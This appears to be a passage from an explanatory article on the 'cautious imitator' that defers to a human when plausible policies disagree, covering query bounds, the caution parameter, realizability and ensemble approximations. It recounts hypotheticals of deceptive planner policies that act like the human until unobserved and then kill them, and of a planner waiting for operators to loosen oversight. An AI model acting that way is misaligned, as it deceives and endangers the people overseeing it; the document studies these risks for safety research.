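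Policies that behave almost identically offer more room to reduce the queries. Suppose a salesperson gives a discount exactly half the time, and the list contains every rate to 40 binary places, all with equal weight. The true rate has a weight of about 2^-40, but the rates within 0.0005 of it have a combined weight of 0.001.

The Bayes mixture gets the benefit of this combined weight automatically. The probability it gives to the human's actions includes the contributions of the whole group, so its total expected KL divergence over T steps is at most:

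ln(1/combined weight) + T · (largest divergence per step within the group)

Here the first term is 6.9. The rates in the group differ from the truth by at most 0.0005, which gives a divergence of about 0.0000005 per step, or 0.5 over a million clients. The total is 7.4, compared with 27.7 from the exact policy's own weight. Over a longer run, a narrower group gives a better limit.

The cautious imitator ranks policies individually, so it does not get this benefit. A designer could list each group as a single policy, the Bayes mixture of its members, and give it their combined weight W. The mixture is a valid policy because it gives every action a probability after every history. Theorems 1 and 2 then hold with W in place of w for a human drawn at random from the group in proportion to the members' weights.

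The gain disappears for a particular human. If a member holds a billionth of the group's weight, an average over the group allows that member's results to be a billion times worse. The chance of losing the group is at most α/W on average, but the limit for this member is still α/w, so the designer has to lower α as far as before. The limit on queries also returns to about its old value.

Grouping also weakens the protection, because the imitator's probabilities would stay below those of the group's mixture rather than the human's. If a few policies in the group would occasionally take an action that the human never takes, the imitator might take it without asking. To rule this out, the designer needs groups whose members all avoid the same actions, which the general theorem does not require.

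### Learning the parts separately

The structure of the list in the restaurant simulation reduces computation. The twelve features are independent, so the program stores only 36 weights, three per feature, and multiplies twelve of them to get the weight of any of the 531,441 policies.

Evidence also accumulates faster for some parts than for others. After a thousand steps in Cohen and colleagues' example run, the leading value for one of the first client's features led its nearest competitor by 78 bits of evidence. For one of the third client's features, the lead was only two bits, or four to one.

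Their imitator still forms its top set from whole policies, so Theorem 1 applies to the full list. A designer could instead run twelve small imitators, one per feature, each with three candidate policies and two actions. The theorem holds in any environment, so it covers each small imitator if we treat the other eleven as part of its environment. Each small imitator has w = 1/3. To keep the total chance of losing a true policy at 1 percent, we allow each one a chance of a twelfth of 1 percent.

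The next table compares S for one imitator with the sum of the separate limits. Each client has four features.

| Clients | Features | One imitator for the whole policy | One imitator per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^13 |
| 30 | 120 | 4 × 10^237 | 9 × 10^17 |
| 300 | 1,200 | about 10^2,300 | 9 × 10^21 |

With k features, the limit on total queries for separate imitators grows as k^4 rather than exponentially. One factor of k comes from adding up the imitators, and the other three come from the lower α that each one needs. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the limit by only 16, but the limits are still far too large to be useful.

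Unlike the general theorem, this approach requires the human's policy to divide into parts that the designer knows and the human chooses independently. A client who wants either a Michelin star or unfamiliar local dishes, but never both, doesn't choose them independently. Separate imitators would sometimes request both, because each request is normal on its own. The three concessions that bankrupt a company only in combination would cause the same problem. The designer could treat linked features as a single part, but the limit for that part would again grow exponentially with the number of bits it needs.

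### Which coins MAP prediction learns quickly

One of the four powers of 1/w in S comes from the error bound for MAP prediction, which grows as 1/w in general. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter (2006) asked when this bound shrinks to something proportional to description length. They considered the simplest random source, a coin with a fixed chance of heads. A salesperson who behaves like this coin offers every client a discount with the same probability, whatever has happened before.

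Even here MAP prediction can be slow, as the earlier example of a fair coin and its rivals shows. Suppose there are 2^N coins of equal weight, and the rivals' excess chance of heads starts at 1/4 and halves from each rival to the next. The total expected squared error is then at least (2^N − 5)/84. It takes on the order of 4^k tosses to distinguish the k-th rival from the fair coin. During those tosses the rival may be the leading policy, which gives a squared error of about 4^-k per toss. The two factors cancel, so every rival contributes about the same total error, however close it is to fair.

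This no longer happens if nearby rivals have longer descriptions. Poland and Hutter prove that the total error is at most proportional to description length if describing any rival within 2^-k of the true probability takes a number of bits roughly proportional to k. Probabilities written as finite binary fractions meet this condition when their descriptions are at least as long as the fractions, because a fraction very close to another must have many digits. A rival that is hard to distinguish from the truth then starts with so little weight that it rarely gains the largest weight.

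| List of coins | Bits for the true coin | Total squared error of MAP prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, with rivals ever closer to fair | 20 | at least 12,483 |
| Binary fractions, with a true fraction of 20 digits | 28 | about 14 or less in simulations |

The proven constant for the second list is large, but in simulations the total error did not exceed half the description length. The result also holds when the scale is smoothly distorted, such as when the chance of heads is a polynomial of the fraction. For any finite list, the total error is at most proportional to the number of coins plus the description length, which helps when there are few hypotheses.

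A simplicity prior over all programs does not meet the condition, because a very short program can print a number extremely close to 1/2, such as 1/2 + 2^-1,000,000. Poland and Hutter conjecture that many true values still have a moderate bound, though with a very large constant.

The slow list's error builds up very late. Poland and Hutter show that the expected squared error after n tosses shrinks roughly as 1/n times the description length and logarithmic factors. In the earlier example of 1.9 billion decisions over 60 years, only about the first 15 rivals would have time to matter. This reassurance applies only to sources whose tosses are independent.

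Cohen and colleagues' proof would also require more than the coin result, because it uses an error bound for the average of the n leading policies, for every n. Poland and Hutter's bound covers only the single leading policy. If a bound proportional to L held for all of those averages, the term 24/w in S would become a multiple of L. The factor α^-3 would remain, and α would still have to be below w, so each extra bit would multiply S by about 8 instead of 16.

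Poland and Hutter left open whether their approach extends beyond independent coin tosses. It relies on the geometry of the possible probabilities, which lie on a line, and policies that depend on history have no comparably simple arrangement.

### Counting dimensions instead of bits

Other researchers measure the list of policies by how many times a learner can be surprised. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that sees a series of situations, possibly chosen by an adversary, and decides each time whether to ask an expert whose answers are partly random.

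They use the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest series of situations in which, at every step, some policy that has nearly agreed with the true one so far clearly departs from it. For the earlier sales list, in which each policy but one gives a single client a discount, the eluder dimension is N − 1, the largest possible for N policies. For rules that add up d client characteristics with fixed weights, it is only about d, however many bits each weight needs.

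At each step the learner estimates the expert's probabilities and works out how wrong the estimate could be, given the answers so far. It asks if an error of that size could change which action is the most likely. Suppose the expert's preferred action always leads the next by at least a margin g. For N policies, the number of queries is then at most on the order of:

eluder dimension · ln N / g²

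A similar limit holds for the infinite class of additive rules. With 20 characteristics and a margin of 0.2, the limit is roughly 140,000 queries in a million decisions, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. If each of the 20 weights takes 32 bits, the policy takes 640 bits to describe and 1/w is about 10^193.

With high probability, whenever the learner does not ask, the action it considers best is the one the expert prefers. This holds for any margin, but the number of queries depends on the margin. If the salesperson is almost evenly split between two actions for 100,000 clients, the learner may ask about every one. The human's indecision alone does not make the cautious imitator ask. The imitator also learns to reproduce the human's probabilities, while this learner, when it does not ask, always takes an action that the human would take 60 percent of the time.

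Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Their lower bound uses the *star number*, which counts the situations that can each have a policy that differs from the true one there and almost nowhere else. Christiano's example has this pattern. With a million steps and a suitable list of 1,000 policies, a learner that asks fewer than 1,000 times will make at least 1,000 more errors with some expert than that expert's preferred actions would.

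The method's extension to imitation, where actions affect later situations, covers only episodes that restart. In that setting, asking the expert has a large advantage over learning from recorded demonstrations alone. If the expert's answers are noisy, the number of samples needed to learn from demonstrations can grow exponentially with episode length.

### Relying on similar situations

Plaut and colleagues use neither restarts nor prior weights. Their agent first works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random so that the ordinary algorithm keeps learning.

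In place of a prior, the mentor's policy must be deterministic and belong to a known class with a finite dimension of a standard kind, such as the *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best learner when the learner is told the right answer every time. The sales list with one discount per policy has a Littlestone dimension of 1, since a learner can hold the price until it errs once, but that one error may be the catastrophe.

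The *local generalization* condition deals with this. It requires that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between them. This rules out a client for whom the usual action is disastrous even though it is safe for similar clients. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray normally carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. Without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee safety, even when the class has a finite *VC dimension*, a related measure.

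The number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T. How much more slowly depends on n, the number of variables needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and the dimension of the class, the share of steps with a query is T^(-1/(2n+2)).

| Numbers per situation, n | Share of queries over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 10^8 |
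| 2 | 10 percent | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32 percent | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53 percent | 10^44 |

The limit on how much more likely the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponential growth therefore now depends on how many numbers are needed to describe a situation, rather than on how many bits are in the human's policy. Describing a client's email history takes far more than ten numbers.

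## What if the true policy's weight is unknown, or zero?

The cautious imitator's guarantees hold only if the designer sets the caution parameter α below w, the prior weight of the human's policy. But the designer doesn't know that policy and so has to guess w. Cohen and colleagues name this as one main weakness of their results. They "cannot offer general guidance" on estimating w, because the answer depends entirely on the prior. The other main weakness they name is the realizability assumption, which requires a policy on the imitator's list to match the human's exactly. If none does, w is zero and no α is small enough.

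### When α is too high

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gave an example of what can happen when α is too high. In the example, the list contains 10^10 policies of equal weight, one of which is the human's. The others are planners, each with its own goal. They all foresee that the human will smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves, so they act exactly as the human would until the human is distracted. Then they all choose the same action, which kills the human.

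Suppose α is 10^-4. With equal weights, the policy in n-th place has 1/n of the running total, so only the first 10,000 policies enter the top set. If the imitator breaks ties at random, the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If the true policy is left out, the policies in the top set all agree at the fatal moment, so the imitator doesn't ask.

The imitator can't correct the error beforehand, because it updates its weights only when it queries, and it never queries when the top set is unanimous. The planners disagree afterwards, so the imitator starts querying, but the human is dead and every query returns an empty action. Bayes' rule then favours policies that do nothing from that point on. The commenter said the imitator would in effect conclude that the human had always intended to be killed.

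Cohen replied that designers can make the true policy as likely as they want to stay in the top set forever by choosing a small enough α. The commenter agreed that the method works here once α is below 10^-10, because the top set is then the whole list. The table shows the effect of several values of α when there are two actions. S is again the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities.

| α | Policies in the top set at the start | Theorem 2's limit on the chance of losing the true policy | S |
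|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | none | 5 × 10^23 |
| 10^-9 | 1 billion | none | 5 × 10^38 |
| 10^-11 | all 10 billion | 10 percent | 5 × 10^44 |
| 10^-12 | all 10 billion | 1 percent | 5 × 10^47 |
| 10^-15 | all 10 billion | 0.001 percent | 5 × 10^56 |

### When α is too low

Each time the designer divides α by ten, S grows a thousandfold, but the actual number of queries may hardly change. In the commenter's example, an imitator with an α of 10^-11 or less asks only once, because all the planners depart at the same moment and one answer refutes them. In the restaurant simulation, by the earlier rough calculation, dividing α by 1,000 would add about 90 queries to the 487. No theorem guarantees that so few queries would refute the rivals to a real person's policy, so a designer who chooses a very low α based on these cases risks giving the human more queries to answer.

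The designer knows that w is 1/N when the prior is a list of N equally likely policies, but has to estimate the description length L when using a simplicity prior. Suppose the designer sets α at a hundredth of the weight implied by that estimate.

| True length compared with the estimate | Limit on the chance of losing the true policy | S compared with its value for a correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
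| 20 bits shorter | 1 in 100 million | 10^18 times larger |
| 10 bits shorter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion times larger |
| Equal | 1 percent | the same |
| 5 bits longer | 32 percent | 33,000 times smaller |
| 7 bits longer | none | 2 million times smaller |

So underestimating L by seven bits removes the guarantee. Published estimates of the information in a person differ by hundreds of trillions of bits, and switching programming languages alone can change L by more than seven bits.

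The designer can err on the safe side by capping program length and setting α for the longest allowed program. The designer then doesn't need to know w, as long as some allowed program describes the human exactly. But S grows eightfold for each bit by which the cap exceeds the length of the human's program. If the cap were a billion bits and the human's policy took only 12.5 million, S would be larger than necessary by a factor with about 890 million digits.

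Cohen thought the requirement was modest compared with the alternatives. Vanessa Kosoy had earlier designed agents that ask an advisor for help, and their guarantees depend on how likely the advisor is to take unsafe actions and how likely it is to take optimal ones. Cohen pointed out that choosing α requires a guess about only one number, however many dangers the environment contains. Kosoy expected any method of this kind to have a parameter like this.

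For those agents, Kosoy described a way to manage without knowing the parameters, by letting them change gradually as the agent plans further ahead. The guarantee then holds eventually, but nobody can say when. Similarly, the designer could lower α towards zero over time. The true policy would almost certainly enter the top set at some point and stay there, because its posterior weight almost never shrinks to zero, but this could happen too late to prevent a catastrophe.

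In practice, operators may be under pressure to raise α instead. In the same discussion, Cohen considered a planner inside a rival model that could not succeed because α was too low. One of its few options was to wait in case the operators quietly raised α after the billionth query.

### When the human's policy is not on the list

The 2021 post gave one reason realizability may be easier for imitation than for other tasks. An agent that models the whole world has to fit that model inside part of the world, whereas an imitator's computer can be bigger than the human it imitates. Still, Cohen and colleagues concede that any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person.

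Kosoy mentioned that the gap would widen in *iterated distillation and amplification*, a proposal for building capable systems out of imitators. Developers train a system to imitate a human, give the human copies of that system as assistants, train a system to imitate the whole team, and repeat. After enough rounds, the team is too complex to simulate exactly, even if the human alone was not.

When w is zero, the limit in Theorem 1 is infinite, but the imitator may still stop asking. Suppose the human offers a discount to half of all clients, and the list has only two policies, one that offers it with probability 0.4 and one that offers it with probability 0.6. They start with equal weight. With α at 0.01, the query probability is 0.2 while both are in the top set. Each answer is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between them by 1.5. After 144 answers on average, one policy has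 more than 99 percent of the weight. The other then leaves the top set, and the imitator never asks again. From then on it offers discounts to either 40 or 60 percent of clients, depending on which policy happened to get ahead.

So the greater danger is that the imitator stops asking too early. If every policy on the list makes the same mistake, the policies in the top set agree on it, and the imitator acts on it without asking the human.

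Cohen and colleagues leave *approximate realizability*, in which some policy on the list is close to the human's, outside the scope of their paper. But they conjecture that if the best approximation on the list would rarely cause certain bad events, the imitator would plausibly rarely cause them either.

In the discount example, the two policies are equally good approximations and the imitator settles on one of them, as the conjecture would suggest. But which approximation is best depends on how distance from the truth is measured. The list in the restaurant simulation gives each feature a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a client's true rate for Michelin stars were 0.99, the value 1 would be off by only 0.01. Its weight would still fall to zero permanently the first time the imitator saw the human decide against a star. The imitator would then settle on 2/3 and leave out the star on one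 night in three. By KL divergence, which determines what Bayes' rule favours in the long run, 2/3 is the best approximation, because 1 is infinitely far from the truth.

The existing theorems do imply a limited version of the conjecture. Suppose the list contains a stand-in for the human's policy, and the human never gives any action more than 1 + ε times the stand-in's probability. Any record of T steps is then at most (1 + ε)^T times as likely with the real human as with someone who follows the stand-in exactly. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore hold over T steps with the stand-in's weight as w, if we multiply both limits by (1 + ε)^T. While the stand-in is in the top set, the imitator's chance of taking an action that the human never takes is at most ε per step. For a salesperson's 500,000 decisions, this gives:

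| ε | Factor on the limits of Theorems 1 and 2 | Largest expected number of actions the human would never take |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^217 | 500 |
| 10^-4 | 5 × 10^21 | 50 |
| 10^-5 | 148 | 5 |
| 10^-6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 × 10^-8 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

A learned model of a person is unlikely to be accurate to two parts in a hundred million. A proof that used more information than the worst ratio at each step might require less accuracy.

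Research on imitation with restarts handles the mismatch by trial and error. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, such as a robot whose body differs from a person's. Some mistakes are unavoidable for these learners, and they must interact with the environment to learn which ones are serious. The paper also proves that it helps to practise in situations the learner's own good policies would reach, as well as in those the expert visits, because some of the expert's situations may leave a less skilled learner too little room for error. A sales imitator that practised this way would lose real clients.

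### Sets of probabilities in place of single ones

In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy thought *infra-Bayesianism* could deal with the failure of realizability. In this theory, which Kosoy was helping to develop, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can describe the parts of the world that the learner can model and leave the rest open. Paul Christiano was "fairly uncertain" that this would work.

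For example, a hypothesis might specify only that the salesperson offers a discount with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This is true of the salesperson who offers it half the time, and also of one whose rate changes with mood from day to day but stays in that range. A short description can therefore be correct about a person even when no program on the list matches them.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how well a learner can do with such hypotheses when it chooses actions to earn reward. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of possible outcome distributions. At each step the environment may pick any distribution in the set, even one chosen to thwart the learner based on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy measure the learner against the *maximin* value, which is the best average reward it could guarantee if it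 knew the correct hypothesis.

Suppose a discount leads to a sale with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, while holding the price leads to one with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. Always offering the discount guarantees an average of at least 0.5 sales per client, so the maximin value is 0.5. The learner's *regret* is how far its total sales fall short of this standard. If holding the price would have produced a sale 90 percent of the time, the extra sales the learner missed don't count toward its regret.

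One of their results covers tasks that restart. With H steps in each episode, S possible states (this S is not the limit in Theorem 1), A actions and T episodes, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most on the order of:

H · √(S³ · A · T)

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so a learner can do well without an exact model of its environment. This supports part of Kosoy's hope. But the bound limits lost reward, not the number of queries. Every episode also offers the same sets of outcomes, so no damage carries over from one to the next.

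Putting sets into the cautious imitator would not work either. If the imitator took the lowest probability in the range from 0.4 to 0.6, it would offer the discount with probability 0.4, hold the price with probability 0.4, and query the human about one client in five. It would keep querying at that rate forever, because no answer can narrow a range that the human really uses. If the imitator instead acted on some distribution within the range, its probabilities might exceed the human's, and the protection against actions that the human would never take depends on keeping them lower.

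Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies a simpler version of the problem, also leaves open when such a method could run efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up this question and points to a related problem that can be solved efficiently given a suitable optimisation routine. In that problem, however, the learner knows the set of distributions in advance instead of having to learn it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements agents of this kind for small, finite problems. None of these works studies an imitator that asks its human for help.

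### What is the prior weight of a neural network?

Developers build a language model by starting with a network with random parameters and adjusting them step by step to fit the data, using *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). They do not keep a list of policies with weights.

Training still has something like a prior, because it finds some networks more readily than others. Kosoy suggested treating a network with random parameters as a draw from the prior. A policy's weight would then be the share of random parameter settings that produce it, and Kosoy expected simple policies to have larger shares. Evan Hubinger thought more in terms of how hard it is for training to find a model. Neither definition gives a designer a number to compare with α, since nobody can count the settings that would reproduce a particular person's policy.

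Hubinger at first objected that Cohen's proof assumed away *inner alignment*, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Developers cannot simply decide that their network will be a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Hubinger that the result mostly leaves out what makes the problem hard and risky in practice, but agreed with Kosoy that it doesn't assume the problem away. In Cohen's setting, Bayes' rule plays the role of training. It selects among models, some of which may have goals of their own, and the algorithm has some probability of preventing a bad selection from doing harm.

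Hubinger accepted this reading and became more enthusiastic about the paper, but still doubted that real training would resemble it. SGD searches locally, moving from one network to a slightly better one, and stops at roughly the easiest model to find that performs well. Hubinger compared this to MAP prediction and saw no easy way to make SGD produce the top several models. Hubinger expected developers to prefer the more efficient local search even if they had unlimited computing power. If a deceptive model is easier to find, Hubinger considered it "cold comfort" that a correct one exists.

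Cohen doubted that such a narrow search could produce general intelligence. People form several hypotheses and test them against each other, even to work out what someone meant by a remark, so a capable system would presumably do the same. Hubinger answered that this testing might happen inside the trained network rather than in the search that produced it, much as evolution produced scientists without doing science. That possibility is a serious problem for the cautious imitator, because its guarantee requires the outer process to compare the candidates. A single network that weighs hypotheses internally may already have the wrong goal.

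### Ensembles in place of the top set

Kosoy replied that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian reasoning in some sense, and suggested several ways to recover the missing rivals. Besides training several networks from different random starting points, a developer could add noise to the training or evolve a population of networks. For each prediction, a developer could train a second network to fit the same data but predict the opposite. If the second network trained about as quickly as the first, or its parameters were about as small, the rival prediction would be nearly as plausible and the system should ask. This test is a direct search for a rival that the other methods might miss, but it requires a training run for every decision.

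Some experiments support the general idea. Cohen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Menda and others, whose imitator deferred to the demonstrator when, among other conditions, the members of an ensemble disagreed enough. It was more robust, though it was tested in a setting with restarts.

A simple calculation shows how large an ensemble would have to be. Suppose that each training run produced a policy at random, in proportion to posterior weight, and independently of the other runs. The number of networks needed for a 99 percent chance of including the true policy would be:

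| Posterior weight of the true policy | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 |
| 1/10 | 44 |
| 1/100 | 459 |
| 1/10,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

An ensemble is therefore practical only if the data have already given the true policy a substantial share of the weight. An ensemble of ten networks will usually miss policies with much less than a tenth of the weight, so it corresponds roughly to an α of 0.1. But a 99 percent guarantee from Theorem 2 requires an α of about 2 × 10^-8 for the 19-bit policy in the restaurant simulation.

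The runs would also not be independent because, as Hubinger pointed out, networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Another commenter distrusted the prior built into neural networks and worried that the models in an ensemble might share errors and that none might resemble the human, but still considered an ensemble safer than a single model. Cohen agreed that the errors might be shared, and claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Cohen thought the main difficulty was that neural networks lack proven limits on their errors. Cohen mentioned Gated Linear Networks, which have such limits, as a possibly safer building block, but Hubinger was not convinced that they would help.

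In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that it was "an open question how to tractably approximate" the cautious imitator, and that new ideas might be needed. No leading language model was trained this way, and they hoped for a major industry effort to train one. Published attempts from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In Cohen's 2026 work with Ebtekar, the agent avoids the problem by handing control to a mentor when predicted value falls, so it needs no top set of human policies.
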